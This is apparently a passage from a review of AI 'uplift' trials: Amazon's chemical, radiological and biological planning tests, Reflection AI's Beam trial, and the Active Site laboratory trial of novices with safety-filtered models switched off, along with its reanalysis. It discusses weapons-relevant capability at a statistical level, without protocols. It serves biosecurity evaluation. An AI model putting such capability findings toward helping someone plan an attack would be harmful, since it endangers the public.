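The chemical and radiological plans earned expert-level ratings at almost the same rate, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Using the ratings to predict uplift would therefore have given the wrong answer for chemistry. Amazon reports these ratings only for plans written with the model, so it is unclear how many internet-only plans would also have earned them.

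AISI's May 2024 finding covered chemistry as well as biology, but most uplift trials have tested only biology. Amazon also tested chemistry and found no gain in the scientific quality of the chemical plans. Revised plans improved on operational matters, such as avoiding the police, and Gupta and colleagues say this gain approached the threshold. But the crossover group had four more hours to work on its plans, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

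The graders' estimates of success are harder to interpret. For chemical plans written with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 11%, and the chance of mass casualties also at 11%. If both figures were right, nearly every attack that reached delivery would cause mass casualties. In the historical data that Amazon used, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of a weapon, and 11 of those 214 (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties. The graders may have judged absolute risk poorly, but a comparison between plans that the same people graded blind could still be valid.

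Anthropic's trial with ten chemists suggests the opposite. The two results can both be true if trained people gain more than novices, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. Other evidence on chemistry is even thinner. Reflection AI assessed its Beam model's chemical knowledge with a multiple-choice test, on which Beam scored 62.4%.

When results are measured as probabilities, Amazon's rule requires a rise of at least 10 percentage points for uplift to count as "material". A model that raised the chance of success from 3% to 9% (invented figures) would triple the danger and still fall short, while a rise from 50% to 60% would be large enough, though the danger would grow by only a fifth. The rule also requires the gain in both kinds of plan, which excludes a model that helps people start but not revise. These requirements guard against false alarms, so a finding of "no material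 uplift" in chemistry and biology does not mean that the model had no effect there.

Amazon changed the model's training and content filters after the radiological result, and says the model then stayed below the thresholds in a new test.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which 20 novices had five hours to plan a laboratory project on a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Beam had scored 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 21.1%, yet nine of the ten people using it scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the web.

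Amazon and Reflection each tested their own model before release, which gave them an interest in a reassuring result, although Amazon did publish an unwelcome one. Both studied people with little training, who had hours rather than weeks to write plans that nobody would carry out. The results offer some reassurance about what novices can plan on paper, but they are much weaker evidence about trained biologists and chemists.

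## Whether help on paper carries over to the laboratory

The trials described so far ended with a written answer or plan. In summer 2025 the research non-profit Active Site tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a working laboratory, and about half of them had AI models to help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported that few people in either group finished the core tasks, and that the group with models did no better than the group without.

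Rodriguez and colleagues note that some people thought this confirmed that tacit knowledge keeps novices out, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from the biological sciences. The study randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The model group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. Neither group could ask another person for help, and the internet-only group could read online forums but not post on them.

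The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no protocols. Participants had to find out for themselves what to do and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them were the core steps: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, but before learning who had used models, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, which made the task easier for both groups.

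| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting (a warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

Each P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. For the core sequence that probability is 76%, so the result gives no sign of a benefit. For cell culture it is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The tests were one-sided, designed to detect only a benefit and not harm. An ordinary two-sided test would have roughly doubled the P value for cell culture.

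The best evidence that models helped at the bench still comes from cell culture. Model users succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of model users succeeded, against 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out the people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing several tasks, so a single P value below 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks.

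### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished the core sequence: four model users and five people in the other group. One more success among the model users and one fewer in the other group would have reversed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

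Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected far more participants to finish, with 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group doing so. They chose the size of the trial to detect a gap that large. Cell culture went about as well as the pilot had suggested, but cloning and virus production were much harder. Among people without models, the completion rate for cloning was 58.5% in the pilot and 18% in the trial, and the rate for virus production was 42% in the pilot and 12% in the trial.

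The trial therefore had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues put the power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. With an internet-only success rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. If models had nearly doubled the number of novices who could finish, a trial like this would have missed the effect about two times in three.

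The main outcome also required the same person to succeed at every task. In the model group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four did both. In the internet-only group, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, and five did both. The model group had more successes across these two tasks, the hardest ones (26 against 23), but fewer people who succeeded at every task.

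To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that success at a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI models, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had registered in advance. The estimate makes a very large effect unlikely but is consistent with a modest effect or none.

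The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well may lead at every later step without doing anything better there. A separate analysis avoids this problem by measuring how far each person got. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

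How people used the models may explain some of this. Model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. Between the second week and the last, model users became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some bench skills better than text.

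More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can pick up basic techniques quickly. The low success rates in cloning and virus production fit better with Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written information is not enough, but they do not show which kind of knowledge the novices lacked.

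The trial was also easier than a real project because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks, could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for advice.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished. Only four did, and chance cannot plausibly explain so large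 a difference.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with median success rates of 30% without a model and 40% with one. They expected models to raise success by only a third, and their main error was overestimating what beginners can do. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. They were nearly right about beginners but expected models to double the success rate. The trial did not find a doubling but cannot exclude one.

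The result changed opinions about risk only a little. In a second survey, taken after they had learned the outcome, 65 of the forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their earlier estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. But the median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was a success rate of only 7% with models, rising to 11% in 2030.

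Luca Righetti of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was one of the trial's two senior authors. In a personal commentary, Righetti argues that the trial was valuable because it surprised most experts and because it established how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed widely about. Righetti takes the result to mean that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

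Righetti also describes the trial's limits. It covered only the danger of a novice attempting unfamiliar laboratory work, and did not test whether models help teams of experts design something new. It also did not separate what the models could do from what the participants could get out of them. People may be slow to learn how to use a new model, and developers can take months to build useful tools around it, so a trial run soon after release may understate the help the model will eventually give.

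### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The models in the trial may have given good instructions that the novices could not carry out. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this explanation in November 2026 by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on molecular cloning, the only task at which the model group did worse.

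Before starting the bench work, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a model should be able to help with them. By the original count, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

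But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

| Model group, molecular cloning | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
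| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

In the recount, much of the failure came from what people chose to attempt before they began laboratory work. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out.

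This doesn't prove that better advice would have produced more successes, because the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random selection. They may have been more careful or more able than the others, which would probably also have helped them at the bench. If the other 31 had received the right plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. If only 10% of them had succeeded, there would have been about three more, for a total of 15, or 19%, which is hardly different from the 18% who succeeded without a model. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that success at the bench "could be as high as 41%".

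A participant may also make a wrong choice because they left out information the model needed or ignored a correct answer. But there is separate evidence that the models caused at least some of the errors. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that model users requested materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. AISI also reported in 2025 that models could find the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to put them together in the right order. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving a randomly chosen half of the novices the correct plan and leaving the rest to work it out.

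Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and handle badly written questions much better. The improvement with badly written questions may be just as important, since novices are the most likely to ask them. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. If bad advice caused much of the failure in 2025, the trial's result may already be out of date. But testing a model's advice cannot show how many people would succeed by following it.

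Newer models still make many mistakes in planning laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments, and asked nine models to make suitable changes. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2% of the available marks, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Adapting a protocol to a new experiment is a broader skill than making the choice the novices got wrong in 2025, so a model could have mastered one without the other.

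### Two other sources of laboratory evidence

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a more favourable result for AI help, but only ten participants. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

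If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five model users had succeeded. It is unclear whether two or three people in the other group had, because the paper gives a total of three but its counts for the separate attempts add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what either group could have done without that help.

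The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In preliminary sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, people repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. People found o1's written answers more reliable but sometimes so long that reading them slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and record in detail where people get stuck. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports keeping detailed records, though they cannot replace a comparison group. Without the notebooks, nobody would have known how many participants had started with an unworkable plan.

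AISI has made the claim that most supports carry-over to the laboratory. It wrote in December 2025 that novices in its own studies had completed difficult laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not say how many people took part, how many succeeded or how a group without a model did. Its statement therefore shows that people can succeed when using a model, as four did in the Active Site trial, but not that the model caused their success.

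The link between use and success is also hard to interpret. Persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, and someone whose experiment is going well has more occasions to ask. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of model use and success in cell culture. Their odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a range from 0.71 to 2.73, so it does not contradict AISI's finding. AISI said it aimed to publish more of this research.

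### The trials that are missing

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested people using 2026 models. The closest recent work is a test, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of a simulated laboratory project as it could by itself. Such a test can reveal errors in planning, but it leaves out the manual work at which many novices fail.

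One difficulty is that laboratory trials take much longer than the days or few weeks companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti counts four leading models that came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of a major set of biology test questions, and finding people who can run such a study is a greater obstacle than the money. Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check whether the quicker written tests can still be trusted. A dangerous model could still be in use for months before a trial identified it. Righetti accepts that delay for models whose safeguards a company can tighten later, but not for models that cannot be withdrawn once released.

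There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with trained participants, although the written trials suggest that trained people may gain more than novices. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in skill, and because success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

Each of the three sets of laboratory results either concerns biology or does not specify which tasks the novices performed. In chemistry, the evidence is still limited to written answers and plans. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists chemical synthesis and work with PhD students among possible extensions of its method.
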